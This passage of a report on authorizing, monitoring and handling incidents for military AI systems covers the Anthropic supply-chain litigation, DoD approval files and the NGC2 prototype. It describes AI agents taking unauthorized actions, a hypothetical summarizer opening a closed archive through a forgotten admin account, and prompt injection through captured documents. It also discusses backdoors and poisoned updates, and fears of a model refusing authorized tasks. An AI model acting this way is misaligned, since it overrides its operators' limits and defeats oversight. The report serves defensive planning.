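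The department had acted under two laws, and Anthropic challenged its actions in separate courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March and ruled against the government on August 27. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that the designation didn't fit the law behind it, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. She interpreted the law as covering covert acts, which would exclude openly insisting on a contract term.

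The appeals court in Washington, D.C., considered the other law, which refers to "any person" who may "manipulate" a product. It refused in April to suspend the designation and upheld it on September 25 by two votes to one. The majority found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorized, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the law turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

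Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive since 2018. The court doesn't appear to have ruled on the request by late November.

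For now, the department can keep removing Claude and can forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, though other federal agencies may still buy it. The summarizer's owner therefore can't choose Claude and has to make sure no contractor uses it when working on the summarizer.

### Each side's case

Michael first argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. He also said Anthropic's leaders had expected officers to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to a usage limit. Such a call would be a serious problem for an officer with minutes to act. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any role in operations beyond its usage limits.

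The government later dropped the claim that Anthropic could control a deployed copy and instead argued that the company might deliver a poisoned update. Judge Lin treated the change as a sign that officials had looked for reasons after making the decision. The appeals court thought it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory push updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

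Supporters of the department also make a broader argument about reliability. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of mission-critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses. Commanders can't plan around a model if they don't know whether its supplier will permit a task tomorrow.

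On November 20 Michael told CNBC that Anthropic's terms barred battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those limits are much wider than the two in dispute in February. He may have meant terms that Anthropic had already offered to drop.

Anthropic's main response is that a department that distrusts a supplier can stop buying from it. In May, the company's lawyer argued that Congress required officials to consider such milder steps first. The government's lawyer replied that the department had to act quickly and faced a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the court had interpreted a law meant for hostile foreign actors so broadly that it could apply to any government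 contractor, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

The fear of a poisoned update is technically sound, since tests can't rule out a backdoor that the supplier planted. But it applies to every supplier, and the government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic differs from the other suppliers in its dispute with the government. It's also hard to see why this risk would require an immediate ban, because the department could have kept the version it had already tested and declined the next one.

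### Are usage limits a risk or a safeguard?

How much a usage limit endangers a mission depends on how the supplier enforces it. A filter on the supplier's computers can stop a lawful operation, by mistake or on purpose, so the Pentagon's objection is strong in that case. Refusals trained into the weights won't change halfway through an operation, and testers can look for them beforehand, though they may miss some. A limit that exists only in the contract can't block a prompt, but it can cause trouble later if the supplier sues, ends the contract or withholds the next version.

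A contractual limit is also a weak safeguard. Anthropic said it couldn't see how the department used Claude Gov, so it might never learn that someone had used the model for mass surveillance. The limit would mostly restrain officials who already intended to follow the contract.

Even so, the limit on autonomous warfare was useful technical information. A developer that has tested its model for years was telling a customer that the model wasn't ready for that use. An authorizing official should want that warning in the approval file, whatever the contract permits. Suppliers may be less candid if they think they could lose their military business over a warning. The department could record the warning, run its own tests and make its own decision, without giving the supplier a veto.

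Anthropic's limit on surveillance is harder to defend as a matter of security because it rested partly on a view of what the law should forbid. Elected officials and courts have a better claim than a company to decide that. The counterargument is that the law changes slowly, and a company doesn't have to sell a product for a use it considers wrong.

Neither limit would have affected the two example systems much. Summarizing foreign intelligence was permitted, and people choose the targets after the drone sends its labels. If the army later let the drone attack on its own, a supplier with Anthropic's terms would object, and the owner would need a different model or a new agreement.

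### Removing the ability to interfere

The White House accepts "contractual clauses" as a way to meet its requirement, but a supplier that holds an administrator's password can still switch the model off after promising not to. The army could sue, but not in time to help the analysts who need a summary that night. A hacker or disloyal employee who gets the password would not be a party to the contract.

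The owner should therefore test the system as well as read the contract. For the summarizer, staff could cut every connection to the supplier for a month, restart all the machines, and set the clocks on a test copy past the end of the license. They could also try to install an update that the army hasn't signed. For the drone, they could repeat the startup test without a radio link after each software change. If the model keeps running and the unsigned update fails, the owner has much better evidence than a signed contract that the supplier can't disable or change the system.

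These tests don't cover a supplier that stops helping. Even if nobody changes the drone's model, it will become less useful as the enemy repaints its trucks. To retrain it without the supplier, the army needs the training data and code as well as the weights. The supplier could place them in escrow, where a neutral third party holds them and releases them if the company fails or abandons the product. Some civilian software buyers already use this arrangement. An army could realistically retrain a small image model this way, but few could retrain a large language model even with the data, code and weights.

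Isolation also delays security fixes. Suppose the supplier corrects a newly discovered weakness every 30 days, and the army takes 10 days to carry each new version across, test it and install it. The summarizer then spends a third of its time with a weakness that the supplier has already fixed elsewhere. If the army takes 30 days, the summarizer always has such a weakness. An enemy can compare the old and new public versions to work out what the supplier fixed, then write documents that exploit the weakness in the army's older version.

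The army can shorten the delay by approving some changes in advance. Staff might install server patches and new input filters within a day, with a tested way to undo them, while new weights always go through the full tests. The army also has to replace the supplier's monitoring. Claude Gov's risk scores were useful only if somebody inside the government looked at them.

With fast patching, an isolated copy still seems the best compromise for the summarizer. The drone should carry weights that the army holds.

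### What the memorandum leaves open

Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz raise different objections in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*. Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, thinks the White House settled who controls a deployed system but not who decides what it may lawfully do. The developer, the president's lawyers, the courts or Congress could decide, and he wants Congress to set the limits. He also warns that a standard's value depends on how well it can be verified. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, doubts that people will trust the administration to respect the checks on its power. The civil liberties group EPIC goes further in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), dismissing the memorandum's assurances on constitutional rights as "lip service".

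Suppliers face uncertainty too. The White House ordered agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. It didn't say whether asking for a usage limit in negotiations counts as such conduct. Agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year, for example for urgent operations. In October the department issued standard contract language for AI purchases, but *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes templates for Trump's rules on political neutrality. There appears to be no public template for the supplier clause, so owners may have to write their own.

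The memorandum also doesn't protect users from the government's own decisions. When officials end a contract, analysts lose the model as they would if the supplier had switched it off, though with more warning. Horowitz asks how the country benefits from giving up the technology of one of the world's leading AI companies. Although the summarizer's owner can't settle that question, they can have a second model tested and installed before anyone cancels the first.

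## Authorizing the system, monitoring it and responding to incidents

By this stage the owner has a hosting plan, supplier records, test results and a contract, but can't switch the system on until the authorizing official reviews the evidence and grants an authorization to operate.

### What the official authorizes

The authorization covers the infrastructure layer, and the model doesn't get its own. DoD describes two teams working in parallel. One takes the servers or the on-board computer through the full Risk Management Framework, and the other puts the model through Assess Only, a shorter review the department uses for components of a larger system. The second team's findings go into the first team's file, an assessor reviews everything, and the official decides whether to grant the authorization.

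This arrangement saves time when the model changes. According to DoD, adding a model to an approved system typically doesn't require a new authorization unless it changes the system's risk, and the authorizing official makes the final decision on that. A headquarters could therefore replace the summarizer's model without repeating the approval of its servers. But a new model could change every summary under the same authorization. The risk has clearly changed if the new model can send messages and the old one couldn't. Even if the new model only writes better English, someone still has to check that it resists a hostile sentence in a captured notebook as well as the old one did.

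DoD groups autonomous vehicles with weapon systems, which need the full procedure and must comply with the directive on autonomy in weapons. The drone labels vehicles but doesn't attack them, so its owner might argue that it is only an edge device. Some edge devices go through Assess Only themselves, and the evidence about the model is then filed with the device's evidence under a larger system. The owner should settle early whether the drone is a weapon system or an edge device, because otherwise two offices may each assume that the other has the model's evidence.

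Because the drone also sends its labels to a targeting network that someone else runs, DoD requires a written agreement describing how the two systems interact. One reason is that the network's defenders might otherwise mistake the AI system's activity for an attack.

### The drone's approval file

DoD wants the model's part of the file to contain records of the model's origin and training, scan and test results, a software bill of materials, records of changes, and a recommended rating for confidentiality, integrity and availability.

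Appendix B of the guide helps the owner decide which controls this evidence should support. It divides a system's life into acquisition and design, development, deployment, and monitoring. For each stage, one table lists threats, mainly from ATLAS, the nonprofit MITRE's public catalog of attacks on AI. A second lists controls from CNSSI 1253 and marks whether each applies to the infrastructure layer, the model or both.

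The tables don't match individual threats to individual controls. For deployed systems, DoD lists 23 threats beside a single paragraph of general advice, and then more than 100 controls in a separate table. The owner has to do the matching. For the drone, part of the result might look like this:

| Threat in Appendix B | Controls in Appendix B | Evidence in the drone's file |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised supply chain | Provenance (SR-4), validation as genuine (SR-4(3)) | Ownership declaration, AI bill of materials, signature check on delivery |
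| Poisoned training data | Two-person approval of changes (CM-5(4)), integrity checks (SI-7) | Records from both labeling teams, backdoor scan and its conditions |
| Evasion | Input validation (SI-10), predictable behavior (SI-10(3)) | Results of test flights over painted and covered trucks |
| Extraction of the model | Encryption of stored data (SC-28(1)), tamper resistance (SR-9) | Time and cost of extraction in a laboratory, rate of accidental erasures |
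| Denial of service | Failure in a known state (SC-24) | Startup without a radio link, flight home without the model |

The match is weakest for evasion. Input validation usually means checking that data has the right form, for example that a date field contains a date. A photograph of a painted truck would pass that check, so the drone could satisfy both controls and still miss the truck. The test flights are the useful evidence, but no control in the table for deployed systems specifically requires them. Penetration testing appears only in the table for development.

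DoD also lists integrity checks and 21 logging controls only for development, even though the drone needs both once deployed, to verify its model at startup and to record its labels. The standard control sets in CNSSI 1253 should supply most of them anyway. DoD calls the appendix a "reasonable starting point" and doesn't claim that it is complete, so an owner should read all the tables together.

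Some of the recommended controls don't suit the drone. A limit on failed logins is of little use because there is no user at a keyboard. DoD also lists automatic software updates for deployed models, but an update that installs itself would make the drone's test results out of date. The owner can leave out these controls and give the reasons in the security plan.

DoD also recommends asking the intelligence community whether an AI system gives US forces a technical advantage. If it does, the anti-tamper rules should apply. Asking would be a good way for the drone's owner to find out whether the model is worth expensive protection against capture.

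### How much evidence is enough

DoD acknowledges that there is "currently no one-size-fits-all answer" to how much security evidence is sufficient. Each organization sets its own tolerance for risk, so two officials could review the same evidence about the drone and reach opposite decisions while both following the rules.

There are good reasons not to set a single standard. A model that searches training manuals doesn't need the same proof as one that helps find targets, and researchers can't yet say what score on a backdoor scan makes a model safe. But without a threshold, an official has little to justify a delay or refusal when a general wants the system immediately, and suppliers can't plan for a test if they don't know the pass mark.

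The owner can reduce the problem by agreeing on pass marks with the official before testing starts. DoD encourages teams to find out "precisely what each control gate must validate" before a model moves to the next stage. For the drone, the owner and the official might agree, for example, that the model must find at least 80 percent of launchers under plain sheets and 60 percent under patterned ones. Writing the pass marks down first makes it harder to lower them after a bad result.

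A second weakness is that, according to DoD, authorizing officials "are not responsible for model performance", although they should consider performance figures in their decisions. This makes sense for ordinary errors, because an expert in network security has no special knowledge of how often a model should recognize a launcher in fog, and other offices in the department test for that.

Separating performance testing from security review works badly when an enemy causes the error. Suppose the model finds 95 percent of uncovered launchers but only 40 percent of those under a patterned sheet. The performance testers can correctly report that it met its accuracy target on ordinary photographs, and the security team can correctly report that nobody broke into the system, but nobody would be responsible for the 55-point drop. The system owner should report the drop to the authorizing official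 and ask for a decision that specifically addresses it.

Even a well-organized file needs people who can judge it. *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department is short of 24,000 cybersecurity workers, out of a workforce of about 240,000. Mark Gorak, the official who gave these figures, said that training for every cybersecurity role will now have to include AI. The shortage figure doesn't show how many of the current staff could question a backdoor scan. If very few can, the authorizing official may end up relying on the supplier's explanation of its own results.

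### Conditional approval and borrowed approvals

An official who isn't satisfied can still grant an authorization with conditions. DoD requires this limited form if the owner has skipped steps or doesn't have enough evidence. The owner lists each deficiency and the work needed to correct it in a plan of action and milestones.

The plan suits a problem that someone can solve, such as a missing bill of materials that the supplier will deliver next month. It suits the drone's weakness against patterned sheets less well, because nobody knows how to remove that weakness completely, so nobody can set a realistic closing date. It would be better to limit how the army uses the drone, which would reduce the risk from the first day. The official could approve it for six months, only at heights where it did well in tests, and only if an analyst sees each photograph before anyone acts on a launcher label.

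An owner may also be able to reuse another organization's approval, which DoD calls reciprocity. Suppose the navy has approved the same image model for a patrol aircraft. The army can reuse the navy's checks on the supplier, its scan of the model file and much of its backdoor testing. It can't reuse the tests against painted vehicles, because the navy's aircraft has a different camera and flies at a different height. DoD wants the official approving the new use to check that the old evidence fits it. Reciprocity can save months, but if the navy's team missed a backdoor, everyone who reuses its approval will miss it too.

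DoD also offers continuous authorization, in which constant monitoring and active defense replace much of the periodic paperwork. This would suit software that changes every week, but in July 2025 the department was still working out what an AI system would have to do to qualify.

### The Army memo on a new command system

In 2025, the authorizing official for a prototype of the Army's Next Generation Command and Control system (NGC2) found serious faults in it. NGC2 connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, received $100 million to build the prototype with partners including Palantir and Microsoft. On September 5, the official, Gabriele Chiulli, wrote an internal memo that called for treating the prototype as "very high risk", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk,’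 U.S. army memo* (2025).

Chiulli described three faults. Any authorized user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or need. The system kept no log of what users did. The platform also ran applications from other companies that the Army hadn't assessed. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws that still needed assessment. Chiulli concluded that an enemy who got in could probably stay undetected.

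Anduril replied that the memo was an "outdated snapshot" and that it had dealt with the concerns during normal development. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. This is consistent with the flaw counts, which concerned other companies' applications. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, described the memo as part of a process for ranking and fixing vulnerabilities. Pomerleau reports in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* that the Army said it had already mitigated several of the risks.

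The access and logging faults seem more serious than the flaws the scanners counted. Scanners flag many flaws that turn out to be harmless, and "requiring assessment" means that nobody had yet checked which ones mattered. But without logs, the Army couldn't have told whether anyone had misused the open access. Open access and missing logs are ordinary faults that a SOC 2 auditor would look for, and none of the reported faults involved a model. A military AI project can therefore fail on basic security before anyone gets to harder problems such as poisoned data or hostile inputs.

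A critic quoted in Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time since July* (2025) would have preferred a discussion of the problems to a memo. Talking is quicker, and engineers may be more open if nobody is taking notes. But a conversation leaves no record for the next official, and a deficiency that nobody writes down is easy to forget when the prototype becomes a product.

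A year later, officials described a much tighter system. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that NGC2 had grown to more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Every application went through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before entering the operational environment, and the Army had excluded vendors that couldn't meet its security requirements. During one test, monitoring tools detected unusual behavior in an application and quarantined it automatically. This looks like progress from September 2025, when the Army couldn't see what its users were doing.

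Most of the evidence for the fixes comes from the people responsible for them, who were speaking to reporters the Army had invited to an exercise. The Army doesn't appear to have published a second assessment like Chiulli's. The quarantine also doesn't show whether the system now limits each user to the data they are cleared to see. In December 2025 Congress was considering withholding half the program's money until it had proof that the system worked (The Washington Times, 2025). By October 2026 the Army had awarded Anduril a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years to expand NGC2, starting with I Corps (Lawrence, 2026).

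An audit published in June 2020 by the Defense Department's inspector general had already found similar faults in how military organizations and their contractors protected the data behind AI projects. They didn't consistently enforce strong passwords, scan their networks for vulnerabilities or look for unusual activity. The audit predates the current guidance, so it is weak evidence about security today, but it shows that a project's military status didn't guarantee good basic security, even at places that handled sensitive AI data.

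### Monitoring a model and monitoring a server

After approval, the owner has to monitor the system and review its controls at least once a year. An official may accept the risk of not monitoring it, but DoD requires a written justification and an exception to policy.

Commercial tools are good at monitoring servers, recording who logs in, which programs run and where data goes. But a model can go wrong while all of these look normal. When the summarizer follows an instruction in a captured notebook, an authorized analyst is logged in, the approved program is running, and the output is an ordinary page of text. Experts at a NIST workshop in May 2026 said ordinary monitoring may miss prompt injection, changes in a model's behavior and unauthorized actions by AI agents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

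DoD wants teams to look for departures from the model's trained behavior and for large amounts of junk data meant to influence its output. It also warns about inputs designed to make monitoring take more resources. For example, if every unusual photograph goes to an analyst, an enemy can use up analysts' time by arranging for the system to receive thousands of them.

Staff could pick ten of the summarizer's summaries at random each day and have an analyst compare them with the original reports. Over a month, these 300 checks would very probably catch a fault that affects 1 percent of all summaries, but they would probably miss an enemy's change to one summary about a bridge.

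For the drones, staff could watch how often each label appears. Suppose the model normally labels 2 percent of vehicles as launchers. In 5,000 vehicles that makes about 100 launchers, and if the vehicles are independent, the standard deviation is

√(5,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 9.9

A fall to 70 launchers would be about three standard deviations below normal, which would rarely happen by chance. Among 500 vehicles, the expected number of launchers is 10 and the standard deviation is about 3.1, so a fall to 7 could easily happen by chance. The army may therefore need many flights to notice a problem. Even then, someone has to look at the photographs to find out whether the enemy has painted its launchers, covered them or driven them somewhere else, because the count doesn't show which.

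Nobody can watch a drone during a flight without radio contact, but the army can prepare for this:

- Before takeoff, technicians run the model on a fixed set of photographs and compare its labels with the correct ones.
- In flight, the drone records every label, the model's confidence, the model's fingerprint, any restart and a small picture of each vehicle. At 20 kilobytes a picture, 2,000 vehicles take up only 40 megabytes.
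- When it regains contact, the drone sends a short count of labels and errors.
- After landing, technicians copy the full log and compare it with those of other aircraft.

The drone should encrypt its log with a public key, and the army should keep the matching private key at the base, so that an enemy who recovers the wreck can't read the log. If the drone doesn't return, the army loses the log too, and flights that end this way are the ones it would most like to investigate.

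Monitoring is easier if the model stops learning before it goes into service. If the drone's weights never change in service, staff can rule out new learning as the cause when its labels change. DoD lists continued training after deployment among the threats, but lets each organization decide when learning should stop. It also wants the owner to decide beforehand what would trigger retraining, such as a specified drop in accuracy on recent photographs.

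### When the AI system causes the incident

In an ordinary cybersecurity incident, the computer is the target, but AI agents can also cause incidents on their own. Between July and October 2026, four AI companies disclosed roughly 30 cases of agents taking unauthorized actions in training or tests, about half of which affected outsiders and some of which took months to come to light, according to an executive of the security company Mitiga in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*.

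On October 16, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for what they call "SI control incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's new term for AI. According to the National Law Review, a control incident occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break the limits its operator has set. A near-miss stops short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. The definition excludes cases where an enemy instructs the agent through prompt injection or a planted backdoor, because the agent's actions then count as instructed.

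| Event | Likely category |
|---|---|
| A sentence in a captured notebook makes the summarizer send a report to the wrong people | Cybersecurity incident, because an enemy gave the instruction |
| Without being told to, the summarizer uses a forgotten administrator account to open a closed archive | Control incident |
| It tries the account, but the archive refuses | Near-miss |
| The drone mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, with no enemy involved | Malfunction, outside both categories |

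The distinction is useful after the incident, because an agent that ignores its limits needs a different repair from one that an enemy has tricked. It is much less useful in the first hour, when staff may know only that a report went to the wrong people. In either case, they should save the evidence and cut off the model's access. NIST may eventually cover the last row too. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency is considering a separate part of its general incident guide for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

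The three agencies wrote the practices mainly for organizations that train or test agents, though organizations that use agents can also apply them. NSA (2026) calls the practices particularly important for people who protect national security systems. The NSA and allied agencies had published separate guidance in the spring for agents already in service, including in defense. Edwards (2026) reports in *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* that the agencies advise users to introduce agents in stages and keep checking them against new threats.

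If the headquarters lets the summarizer search archives and send messages, it could apply the October practices as follows:

1. Before use, staff give the model only the permissions it needs and assume that it will find any mistake in the settings. They can also plant a false file that no honest task would require, with an alarm that goes off if anyone opens it.
2. During use, separate software records the model's actions in a log that the model can't change. Staff treat its output as possibly containing an attack on the monitoring software.
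3. After an alarm, they stop the model, cancel its passwords and save its weights, logs and rejected requests. A person checks the main facts, with help from a model of a different family.
4. Before restarting, they rebuild the system from a verified copy and replay the incident to see whether the new controls would have stopped it. Someone then signs for the remaining risk.

Disconnecting one server may not be enough, because an agent can keep acting through other services it can access. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in the NIST workshop therefore wanted responders to revoke the agent's permissions as well. According to the Mitiga executive, the agencies' October practices list the model, its software, the computer and the network as things to monitor, but leave out the accounts and access tokens through which an agent acts. Mitiga sells security services, so it gains from such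 warnings, but his point holds for the summarizer. The archive's own record of who opened a file is good evidence, because the model doesn't write it.

Investigators also need to know exactly what the model received. Language models can give different answers to the same question, which makes an incident hard to reproduce. The log should include the full input, the model's version and its settings, including any random seed. Some of the 2026 cases took months to discover, so a headquarters that deletes its logs after 30 days could lose the evidence before anyone looks for it.

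The agencies advise pausing similar agents as well as the one that misbehaved, which is harder for an army than for an AI company. A company loses some computing time. If several headquarters use the same summarizer, a pause could leave all of them reading reports by hand in the middle of a battle. The owner should decide beforehand who can order a general pause and what the analysts will use in the meantime. A version of the summarizer with no tools could probably keep running.

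Reporting duties cover only some incidents. A standard clause in defense contracts gives suppliers 72 hours to report a cyber incident that affects certain sensitive information and requires them to keep copies of the affected systems for at least 90 days. The department doesn't use the clause in contracts solely for commercial off-the-shelf products. An agent that goes beyond its task without exposing such information may not trigger the clause either. Reports of control incidents to NIST and the NSA are voluntary unless another law applies. S. 5601, the proposed Senate bill on large AI contractors, would add a duty to report acute risks. The owner can ask for wider reporting in the contract, including reports of near-misses and of incidents at other customers that involved the same model.

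### Speed and assurance

Commanders have good reasons to want quick approvals. A leader quoted in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* called moving too slowly the biggest risk to national security. Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, whose division tested NGC2, told Axios that taking the finished system apart for security scans "would take forever", so the Army scans each piece of software when adding it. Slow approval also weakens security, because soldiers keep using old systems with known flaws while they wait.

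Much of the work can be done before the supplier releases the model. To meet the department's 30-day target, the summarizer's owner could have the servers authorized, the pass marks agreed and the test reports written by then. Staff could check the model file and run the automated attacks in the first week after release, and a red team could test the model for the next two. That leaves about a week for the decision and almost no time for repairs. If the red team finds a fault, the official could let a few analysts try the new model without tools while everyone else keeps the old one.

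The drone doesn't fit this timetable. To test it, its owner has to print patterns, borrow trucks, wait for suitable weather and fly, then repeat most of the flights if the model is retrained. For a system that helps choose targets, an older model whose weaknesses the army has measured is probably safer than a new one with a better average score. But if the enemy has already made the old model unreliable, for example with a new paint scheme, it makes sense to approve the new one conditionally for a few closely watched flights.

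NGC2 suggests that a program can survive early criticism. Chiulli wrote his memo about two months after the contract award, when the Army had a prototype and relatively few users, and the program went on to a far larger contract. Logs and access rules are much easier to add to a small prototype than to a system that several divisions already depend on. An official who raises the same faults during the five-year expansion will probably face much more pressure to approve the system anyway.
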